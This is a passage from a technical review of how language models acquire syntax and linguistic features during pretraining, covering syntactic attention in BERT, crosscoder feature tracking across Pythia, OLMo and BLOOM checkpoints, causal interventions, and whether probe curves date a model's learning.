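For verbs, this result contradicts the prediction that semantics should improve without syntax to compete with it. It agrees with syntactic bootstrapping, the theory that children learn part of a verb's meaning from the sentence structures around it. "Think", for instance, often takes a whole clause as its complement. But the experiment shows only that syntax in the text is a source of information about verbs. The model might learn syntax and verb meaning from the text at the same time, without first building a representation of syntax and then using it to learn what verbs mean.

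### Attention to syntactic neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on the model itself. They trained BERT-Base with three seeds and tracked what they call syntactic attention structure, the tendency of some attention heads to specialise in particular syntactic relations. In "The dog chased the cat", one head might connect "cat" to "chased", and another might connect each "the" to its noun.

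A head gives each word a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from every other word. The researchers converted these weights into a parse of the sentence in three steps:

1. For each word and each head, find the other word with the largest attention weight between them, in either direction.
2. For each type of syntactic relation, choose the head that most often picks the correct parent, meaning the word on which the first word depends.
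3. Use the chosen heads to predict every word's parent, and calculate the percentage of correct predictions.

This method only selects heads and, unlike a linear probe, trains no weights. The researchers tested it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, in which the model should prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself".

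They date each change by where its curve bends upwards most sharply. For a score f and a fixed interval Δ, this is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The rule finds the start of a sudden rise, whereas the steepest-rise rule finds its middle.

In all three runs, the training loss dropped sharply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The parsing score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced both scores with continuous measures, so it doesn't depend on counting answers as right or wrong. The learning-rate warm-up can't explain it either, because it had ended at step 10,000.

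These step counts can't be compared directly with those of the MultiBERT runs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each, so their model had processed about 2.6 billion tokens by step 20,000. (The paper gives 13 million tokens for the first 100,000 steps, but its batch size implies about 13 billion.) In the MultiBERTs, the parsing score had levelled off by step 20,000, the first trained checkpoint.

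The order of the two rises is only weak evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Across all 25 fully trained MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the parsing score, which measures syntactic attention, and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss.

### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

To test for a causal role, the researchers added a term called a regulariser to the training loss:

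loss = masked-token loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser links in the syntax tree. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from the first word to the second in any head, plus the largest weight in the other direction. When λ is positive, attention between syntactic neighbours increases the loss, so training suppresses it, while a negative λ makes training promote it.

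The next table shows the results after 100,000 and 300,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE and BLiMP scores range from 0 to 1, and random guessing on BLiMP would score 0.5.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (100,000 / 300,000) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
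| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed the sudden rise in BLiMP scores and left the model worse at grammar. When the researchers shifted the rise in syntactic attention to other points in training, BLiMP scores still rose after it. Both results support the view that the rise in scores depends on syntactic attention. But the suppressed model still scored well above chance, so the researchers' term "necessary" is too strong for grammar as a whole. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs.

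Promoting syntactic attention helped early in training, but the final model was much worse at predicting words and at GLUE, and at most marginally better at grammar. Forcing more syntactic attention beyond a certain point therefore seems to interfere with other things the model needs to learn.

The suppressed model's loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, much earlier than the normal model's, and for a short time the suppressed model was better. It first improved at predicting words from long stretches of context and only later from short ones. Its attention was also less concentrated on nearby words. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an alternative strategy that uses the content of distant words and normally competes with syntactic attention. Gradient starvation would predict that a competing feature develops sooner when the easy one is absent.

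The timing of the suppression mattered a great deal:

- If the researchers stopped it after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared earlier and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better at step 100,000.
- If they stopped it during the change at around step 6,000, the resulting model was the worst of all those with temporary suppression.
- If they stopped it later still, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came, though the damage to the model's scores was limited.

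The benefit of brief suppression is small and uncertain. The researchers chose the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at step 100,000, so some of its advantage there may be luck. By step 300,000, its advantage over the normal model was no longer statistically significant, so if syntactic attention hinders the learning of other features, BERT appears to recover.

The regulariser also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because words linked in a syntax tree are often next to each other. This could cause some of the damage to grammar. Chen and colleagues recognise that their intervention may act on something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to separate the effect of suppressing syntactic attention from that of suppressing attention to nearby words.

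A structure that matters during learning may not carry all the relevant information in the finished model. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) compared the effect of disrupting specialised syntax heads with that of disrupting random heads. Disrupting the syntax heads affected the model's syntactic predictions significantly more on only one of two measures. They conclude that syntactic information also reaches the predictions by other routes.

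Together, these experiments don't favour either hypothesis. Grammatical ability in BERT partly depends on syntactic attention, which competes with the use of distant words. The evidence for scaffolding is strongest within grammar, and the evidence that syntax helps with meaning is mostly about verbs.

### Introducing linguistic tasks early

Developers often train a model on several labelled tasks together, usually after pretraining, so that each task can benefit from the others. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that this might work better early in pretraining, while the tasks' subspaces overlap, because training on dependencies could then also improve features used for part of speech or named entities. They leave this for future work.

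The proposal depends on the overlap reflecting representations that the tasks share. If the overlap comes mainly from correlated labels, training on one task might teach the model little about the other. The best time to try the proposal is also unclear, because the scores rise most before step 10,000 but the overlap is strongest after that step.

The closest evidence comes from the model in which Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention. It received information from a parser from the first step, much like an additional syntactic task, and ended up worse at most things. However, the pressure continued throughout training and controlled where the model attended. A short period of ordinary dependency labelling would let the model encode the information in its own way, and might have a different effect. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention was beneficial, which also suggests that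 more syntax at the very beginning isn't always better.

Syntactic training can also come late. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) adds a stage before fine-tuning in which a model learns to transform sentences according to their syntax. Some of the model's attention heads then follow syntactic patterns. For example, one head attends to the instruction for objects when the model processes the object of a sentence. This doesn't show whether late syntactic training works better than early multi-task training.

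A direct test would give several copies of a model the same amount of labelled training at different points, such as before step 10,000, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and near the end. Neither Müller-Eberstein and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues made this comparison. The learning rate would need to be the same in every labelled period. In a normal schedule it is close to zero at the end, so late training would look ineffective even if the subspaces had never separated.

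## Tracking features without labelled tasks

A probe can find only the categories it has labels for. Before predicting "are" in the sentence "The teachers near the desk are tired", a model needs some way to recognise that the phrase "near the desk" has ended. The usual probing tasks don't label the end of such a phrase, so their probes would miss a direction that encodes it. The alternative is to search the hidden states for recurring directions first and work out what they mean afterwards.

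Sparse autoencoders, which McCann used to compare seeds, learn a dictionary of directions, called features, from a single checkpoint without labelled tasks. One way to study training is to fit a new autoencoder at every checkpoint, as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) does at six points in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. But feature 16 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 16 in the next, so the researcher has to match features across checkpoints.

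Matching features between checkpoints is unreliable because the dictionaries depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features fitted to one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. If a feature has no match at the next checkpoint, the cause may therefore be the seed rather than a change in the language model.

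### One code for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the same text through n checkpoints of a model. For each token, this gives n hidden states from the same layer, h₁ to hₙ.
2. Combine them into a single list of feature values: f = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + Eₙhₙ + b).
3. Rebuild the hidden state of each checkpoint c from that list, using a separate decoder: ĥ_c = D_c f + b_c.

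The matrices E and D and the constant vectors b are learned. The function σ sets low values to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Column i of D_c is feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint c, written d_c,i. Each feature has one value per token, shared by all checkpoints, but its decoder vector can change direction and length between checkpoints.

In the simplest version, training minimises

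loss = Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_c,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature in proportion to its value and the length (norm) of its decoder vector. Neither term uses labels. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages in which its value is highest.

(The same idea works without any text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a crosscoder to the readout weights of successive checkpoints.)

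### Why the decoder norm traces a feature's growth

Suppose a feature has the value 1 on every plural noun and 0 on everything else. At checkpoint c, being a plural noun shifts the hidden state by a distance s in some direction. If the decoder vector points in that direction and has length n, the feature adds (s − n)² to the error and λn to the penalty. The sum is smallest when

n = s − λ/2

or when n = 0, if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2 and shifts of 0.05, 1 and 3 at three checkpoints, the norms are 0, 0.9 and 2.9. The norm rises as the model encodes plural nouns more strongly, and it would fall again if the model stopped encoding them.

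Only the product of a feature's value and its norm affects the loss. If we halve the value everywhere and double all the norms, nothing changes. Norms can therefore show how one feature develops, but not which of two features is stronger. The example also shows that norms are biased. A shift of 0.05 gives a norm of exactly zero, so a weak feature can look absent, and its date of emergence will be too late. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses artefacts of the sparsity penalty in comparisons of models before and after chat training.

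In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested the decoder norm against linear probes. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether the feature was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so a feature with a larger norm was usually easier to read linearly. But the labels came from the crosscoder, so this check can't show whether its features correspond to linguistic categories.

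### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

Most features followed one of two courses. *Initialisation features* exist at step 0, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. They respond to specific tokens, so they probably carry the same word information that lets a probe score well on an untrained model. *Emergent features* begin to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and peak at many different times. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so some may start a little earlier.

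Once formed, most emergent features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This result is stronger than it sounds because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present in only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%).

Features also change direction. Decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, even for the same feature. After that the features turn more slowly, and their final directions still resemble the ones they had just after step 1,000, which suggests that the later rotation doesn't completely replace those directions. The probing studies didn't compare distant checkpoints in this way, as they measured angles only between neighbouring ones. The resemblance may be modest, since even a cosine of 0.2 would be well above chance in a space of 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues gave all the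 decoders the same starting weights, which may also have favoured similar directions.

More complex features tend to peak later. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

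A clearer order appears among types of feature that they selected from Pythia-6.9B with fixed rules:

- *Previous-token features*, which depend on the word just before the current one, form around steps 1,000 to 5,000.
- *Induction features* respond to repetition. If "Marie Curie" occurs earlier in a text, such a feature is active on the next "Marie" and helps the model predict "Curie". They form mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
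- *Context-sensitive features*, which are active on many tokens within one kind of text, form over the same late period.

### A statistical phase before the features

The training loss drops steeply well before step 1,000, while hardly any new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model spends this time learning word statistics. They compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens in a sample of 10 million tokens. The predictions soon came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value possible using these statistics alone. They call this early period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

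This would explain why few new features are needed at first. Predicting the next token from the current one alone requires only the current token's identity, which the model's starting vectors already carry. The account also fits the morphology results, where correct word forms in Pythia began to grow more probable long before step 1,000.

As further evidence, the researchers estimated how much of the hidden space the features occupy. They assigned each feature a dimensionality,

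D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is the decoder vector scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. Two perpendicular features of length 1 have a dimensionality of 1 each, for a total of 2. If they point in the same direction, each has ½, for a total of 1. In both Pythia models, the total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialisation features become compressed to make room for new ones.

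The two-phase account is a hypothesis based on timing. A crosscoder can detect only features that are sparse and linear, so its failure to find many new ones before step 1,000 doesn't rule out other kinds of internal structure.

### Features behind subject–verb agreement

To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to choosing the right verb. They gave the model pairs of inputs that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". For each feature they calculated

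contribution = (f_i on the first input − f_i on the second) × ∂m/∂f_i

where m is the difference between the scores of "are" and "is". The derivative measures how strongly m responds to the feature. The researchers averaged it over ten points between the two inputs, which makes the estimate more accurate than a single derivative would be.

In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns became important first, including one specialised for plural subjects. Features for the phrase between subject and verb came later. One marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow nouns, and two others mark where such phrases end. Each of these three was the largest contributor at a different point in training. A probe for whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural could show a smooth curve even while the model was replacing one component with another.

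Removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. In a harder task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features also hurt performance on this task, but keeping only those features didn't restore the original performance.

### Three checkpoints at a time

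In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied far fewer checkpoints in more detail, using Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. To choose the checkpoints, they plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity between the middle-layer hidden states of different checkpoints. They picked points where one or both measures changed sharply, plus the end of training.

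In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. A smaller change at 1 billion suggested that the model learned to handle irregular plurals before sentences with a distracting noun. The main Pythia crosscoder therefore uses checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The checkpoints for OLMo were at 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens, and those for BLOOM were at 6, 55 and 341 billion. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features.

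Bayazit and colleagues then measured how much each feature matters to agreement at each checkpoint. They start from

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The feature's *indirect effect* (IE) is the value of m when the feature is set to zero, minus its normal value. A positive effect means that the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is the share of the total at each checkpoint:

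RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

One Pythia feature detects nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Suppose that after "The reactions", the final checkpoint gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, so m = ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. If removing the feature gives both words a probability of 0.4, m becomes 0 and the effect is 1.10. Suppose the effects at the first two checkpoints are 0 and 0.24. Dividing each effect by the total, 1.34, gives shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82. The probabilities are invented, but the shares are the published ones for this feature.

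The next table gives the shares for this and other features.

| Model | What the feature detects | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Pythia | the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Pythia | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Pythia | nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Pythia | prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
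| OLMo | plural nouns after words like "most" | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| OLMo | regular plural nouns | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BLOOM | main verbs, in English only | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM | relative pronouns, in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

As Pythia trains, features for word endings fade, while features for prepositions and whole classes of nouns appear. Many of the late features emerge between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, when accuracy hardly changes.

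In BLOOM, the important features for different languages also come to overlap more. The model was about as accurate at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, but at the earlier point its top ten agreement features overlapped much less across languages, especially among those written in Latin script. This resembles the slow transfer between languages in XLM-R. Even at the end, Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation or brackets.

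RelIE shows only relative importance. A feature with an effect of 0.2 at every checkpoint gets the same three shares as one with an effect of 2. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that first hurts accuracy and later helps it can also look constant.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then checked these estimates by removing the ten most important features for each task one at a time. RelIE had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo for a measure based on decoder norms. The norm is a rougher guide to a feature's importance for a task because a model can encode something strongly without relying on it to choose a verb.

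### What each method can miss

A feature may disappear from a crosscoder while the model still encodes the same information. Ge and colleagues found several features for repeated text in Pythia-160M, each active during a different period of training. These features pointed in similar directions, and after step 2,000 almost exactly one was present at any time. The smallest dictionary, with 6,144 features, had three of them, and the largest had eight. The researchers think this splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often. They suspect that the activation pattern changes slightly during training and that a large dictionary has room for a separate feature for each version.

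Splitting may account for some of the disappearances in OLMo. The table's feature for regular plural nouns matters only at 4 billion tokens, but the same crosscoder has another feature, also described as detecting them, that matters only at 33 billion. It seems unlikely that OLMo lost the category and learned it again. A probe for plural nouns would combine all the relevant directions, so its score would probably stay high throughout.

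The features a crosscoder learns may also depend on the random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds and found that it reconstructed the hidden states well every time. But two dictionaries can reconstruct them equally well with different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose did not test crosscoders, but they found that the kind of autoencoder most similar to Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders was more stable across seeds than a newer design. A probe's directions can also vary between fits, but other researchers can check its score against the same fixed set of labels.

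Crosscoders also reconstruct hidden states incompletely. Those trained by Ge and colleagues left roughly 10–20% of the variance unexplained. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's hidden states with reconstructed ones, the loss rose by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 makes the correct next token about 1.7 times less probable on average. The dictionary therefore misses some of what the final model uses, and the gap is largest at the checkpoint where the most abstract features appear. Probes avoid this problem because they use the original hidden states.

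Finally, people have to name the features, and a name can make a feature seem more specific than it is. One table in the paper describes a Pythia feature as detecting the singular noun "man", while another describes the same feature as detecting the fragment "man", which also occurs in "manned aircraft". The annotators didn't see the RelIE values, so expectations about timing can't have influenced their descriptions. But they found no description for 4 of the 24 top features in the main Pythia comparison, or for 8 of 18 in a comparison of the two earliest checkpoints. A study that counts only named features will therefore tend to miss features that are present early.

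Probes test for a category defined in advance, using sentences where the answer is known, so they can't show that a model divides language up differently. They also give one score for the whole category, which hides changes in the features behind it. Crosscoders can reveal these changes, but they may spread a broad category such as "noun" over hundreds of narrow features, none of which corresponds to the whole category.

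### Where the dates agree

The two methods give the most similar results for when the steep phase starts in Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores for all seven of their tasks begin to improve around step 1,000, which is also when most of Ge and colleagues' features begin to form. Pythia-410M's probe score for singular and plural verbs and Pythia-1B's own accuracy on agreement both rose mostly within the first 2,000 steps. Both methods show that directions change most in early training and more slowly afterwards.

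These dates are not fully independent, because they all come from Pythia models with the same checkpoints and similar training schedules. The learning rate peaks at about step 1,430, so a different warm-up might change the timing of both the probe scores and the features. In OLMo-1B, agreement accuracy had improved by 2 billion tokens, about the same amount of text as 1,000 steps of Pythia, but the checkpoints Bayazit and colleagues chose are too far apart for a precise comparison.

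Most probe scores in Pythia have levelled off by step 10,000, but induction and context-sensitive features are still forming after that. These results are compatible because none of the seven probing tasks tests whether a model recognises repeated text. But even for grammar, the features that support agreement keep changing long after agreement accuracy has levelled off.

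## Whether probe curves date the model's own learning

A probe curve rises when a classifier can predict a label from the hidden states. Researchers who study training often assume that this is when the model learns the category. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated this assumption.

A language model has to learn to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". At least four separate events in training could count as learning this, and each needs its own measurement.

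| Event | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|
| The subject's number becomes decodable | A linear probe on the hidden state predicts singular or plural |
| The model uses it | Changing that information in the hidden state changes the predicted verb |
| The training loss becomes sensitive to it | An unusually large share of the loss gradient lies in the probe's subspace |
| The output shows it | The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" |

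Even the point in training when the subject's number becomes decodable depends on which word's representation the probe is given. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a probe on "keys" can succeed almost from the start, because the word itself is plural and words can be identified from an untrained network's representations. A probe on "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, can succeed only after the model has learned to carry the subject's number across the intervening words.

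### Changing one direction and watching the prediction

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested whether models use the directions that probes find. They built 29 tasks from pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They ran both through the model and took the hidden states at the same word and layer. Then they copied the value along one direction from the plural sentence into the singular one:

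new h = h₁ + (a·h₂ − a·h₁)a

Here h₁ is the singular sentence's hidden state, h₂ is the plural one's, and a is a direction of length 1. If a is (1, 0, 0), h₁ is (−1, 2, 5) and h₂ is (2, 1, 4), the new state is (2, 2, 5), which differs from h₁ only along a. The model then completes its computation from the new state. If it uses this direction to track the subject's number, its prediction should move towards "are".

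The researchers measure the effect as a log odds ratio:

effect = log [ (p(is) / p(are) before) × (p(are) / p(is) after) ]

Suppose the change lowers the probability of "is" from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that of "are" from 0.2 to 0.4. The effect is log(3 × 2), or about 1.8. An effect of 0 means the change made no difference.

The direction *a* can come from a linear probe, since a two-class probe depends on a single direction. It can also come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction to shift the model's prediction as far as possible. The table shows average effects in the fully trained Pythia-1B, measured at the word position with the largest effect in each layer.

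| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect after subtracting a control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The control adapts the idea of selectivity. It keeps the two groups of sentences but replaces the correct continuations with arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "give". A method that can push the model towards these words just as easily hasn't found a mechanism that the model itself uses. DAS loses most of its advantage on this test. (The probe's value goes up because some of its control effects are negative.)

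This is good evidence for probes, at least in finished models. If the effect is measured in natural logarithms, a value of 3.66 multiplies the odds of the other continuation by about 39, while a random direction barely changes them.

### How the route through the sentence changes

Arora and colleagues also followed two tasks through the training of Pythia-1B. One concerns "any", which normally needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the next word should be "some". The other concerns questions embedded in a sentence. After "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the model should predict a word such as "him". If "who" replaces "that", it should predict a full stop, because "who" already stands for the missing person.

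| Task | Step | Words where changing the direction affects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "any" or "some" | 1,000 | "No" or "The", and the main verb |
| | 2,000 | also "has", in the middle layers |
| | 3,000 | also "that" |
| "him" or a full stop | 2,000 | "that" or "who", the next "the", and the last word |
| | after 10,000 | also the main verb |

At first the model moves the information almost directly from the word that differs to the place where it makes the prediction. Later it adds intermediate stops. Because the route changes, "use" doesn't have a single date either, and a probe at the last word could show the same score throughout.

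Arora and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms emerge in discrete stages rather than gradually. But Pythia's checkpoints in this part of training are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a gradual change between two checkpoints would look like a jump.

DAS also can't date the first use of a feature. It found effects even at initialisation, before the model had learned any mechanism, presumably because it can search for any direction that happens to change the output. The probe and DAS largely agreed on which words mattered at each layer, which makes the results for later stages more believable.

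The indirect effects in *Crosscoding Through Time* give an earlier date for agreement itself. Removing certain word-ending features from Pythia-1B already affected its choice of verb at about step 500.

### Probe scores and grammar scores in 32 models

If probes measure what a model has learned about syntax, models with better probe scores should also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* using 32 fully trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, including masked, next-token and encoder-decoder models.

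The researchers trained three syntax probes on each model. Two were versions of the structural probe, which predicts distances in the syntax tree, and the third predicted each word's head. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and measured the percentage of syntactic links the probes recovered. They then tested whether this percentage predicted how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair.

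A model with better hidden states overall might do well on both measures even if the two have no special connection. To control for this, the researchers added a probe that has little to do with syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| Syntax probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
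| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a probe score 10 points higher is expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the probe explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the probe explains nothing. None of the three relationships is statistically significant.

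Agarwal and colleagues then looked at 13 areas of grammar separately. Two probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, where a word such as "themselves" has to match the noun it refers to. No syntax probe significantly predicted accuracy in any other area, including subject–verb agreement. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although its training had nothing to do with them. They therefore suspect that the anaphor result may also be spurious.

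They also checked individual sentences. In four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs, they identified the syntactic link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's result on this link and the model's result on the pair were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time. Chance would produce about the same rate, since two unrelated tests that each succeed 70% of the time would match in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

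### Replies open to a defender of probes

A defender could first point out that the study compares finished models, not checkpoints. Models from different families differ in their training text, tokenizers and design, and any of these differences could hide a relationship that holds within a single run. A probe could still show when Pythia learned agreement, even if its final score didn't show whether Pythia is better at agreement than Llama.

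Almost everything improves during the same early period of a training run, so a probe curve and a grammar curve would rise together even if they were unrelated. Their rising together is therefore weak evidence that the probe tracks grammatical ability.

The sample is also small. The published figures for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, or with a 3-point gain on BLiMP for every 10-point gain on the probe.

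Another reply is that the probes measure the wrong thing, because they have to recover a whole tree, while a BLiMP pair may depend on one relation or on the number of one noun. The probes in *CausalGym* target the specific property that a task depends on, and the directions they find do affect predictions. But the tests on individual links weaken this reply, because they also look at one relevant relation at a time and find little connection.

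Finally, a correlation across finished models is a poor test of causation. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, and they argue that the lack of correlation left nothing to investigate further. However, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models, but suppressing that attention during training still made the model worse at grammar.

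These replies make it reasonable to keep using probes to time a model's learning, but they don't justify ranking models' grammatical ability by probe score.

### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss. Training calculates how the loss would change if each number in a hidden state changed slightly. These rates of change form a vector, the gradient g, which passes back to the earlier layers and determines how their weights change. If much of g lies in the part-of-speech subspace, training is pushing those layers to change their output in that subspace.

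The researchers call their measure *Concept Energy* and calculate it in three steps. They first find the share of the squared gradient inside the subspace:

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the probe's subspace. The sums run over up to eight word positions in each of 1,000 text sequences. Squaring stops gradients that point in opposite directions from cancelling out.

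A larger subspace captures more of the gradient by chance. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures a share of k/d on average, so the next step compares the measured share with this one:

OE = log₂ [ π / (k/d) ]

OE stands for Optimization Engagement. A value of 0 means the subspace captures as much as a random one would, and each additional unit means twice as much.

A probe may partly recognise words, so some of this value may have nothing to do with the concept. The last step subtracts the OE of a control probe trained on random labels:

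Concept Energy = OE (real task) − OE (control task)

Suppose each hidden state has four numbers and there is only one gradient, (3, 0, 4, 0), with squared length 9 + 16 = 25. If the probe's single direction is the first axis, it captures 9/25, or 0.36, of that squared length. A random direction would capture 0.25 on average, so OE is log₂(0.36/0.25) = 0.526. If the control probe's direction captures 0.30, its OE is log₂(0.30/0.25) = 0.263. The Concept Energy is the difference between the two OEs, 0.526 − 0.263 = 0.263.

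In the exact form, k/d cancels when the real and control probes have the same number of directions, so the final measure compares the real probe's share with the control probe's. The correction for size still matters when comparing OE between tasks.

The differences are modest. For part of speech in Pythia-410M, the median Concept Energy from step 64 onwards is 0.38 bits, so the real probe's subspace captures about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control's. For broad categories of verb meaning, such as motion or communication, the median is 0.10 bits, or about 1.07 times as much.

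Wang and colleagues note that Concept Energy doesn't show causal use. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in any direction, including changes that never occur between real sentences. The subspace may also contain information that merely correlates with the labels. The *CausalGym* experiment is closer to a test of use because it transfers a real difference between two sentences and checks the prediction that should depend on it.

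### Whether the loss comes before the probe

Wang and colleagues expected the loss to become sensitive to a concept before a probe could read it well. For 12 tasks, they compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when selectivity rose most steeply. The energy peak came first in 11 of the tasks in Pythia-410M and in 9 in Pythia-1B.

The result depends heavily on how the energy is dated. Two other methods were tried: taking the step where the curve peaks, and taking the step by which the curve has accumulated half its total positive area, with steps on a logarithmic scale.

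| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

("Earlier" means that the energy event precedes the rise in selectivity. Events less than half a checkpoint interval apart count as the same.)

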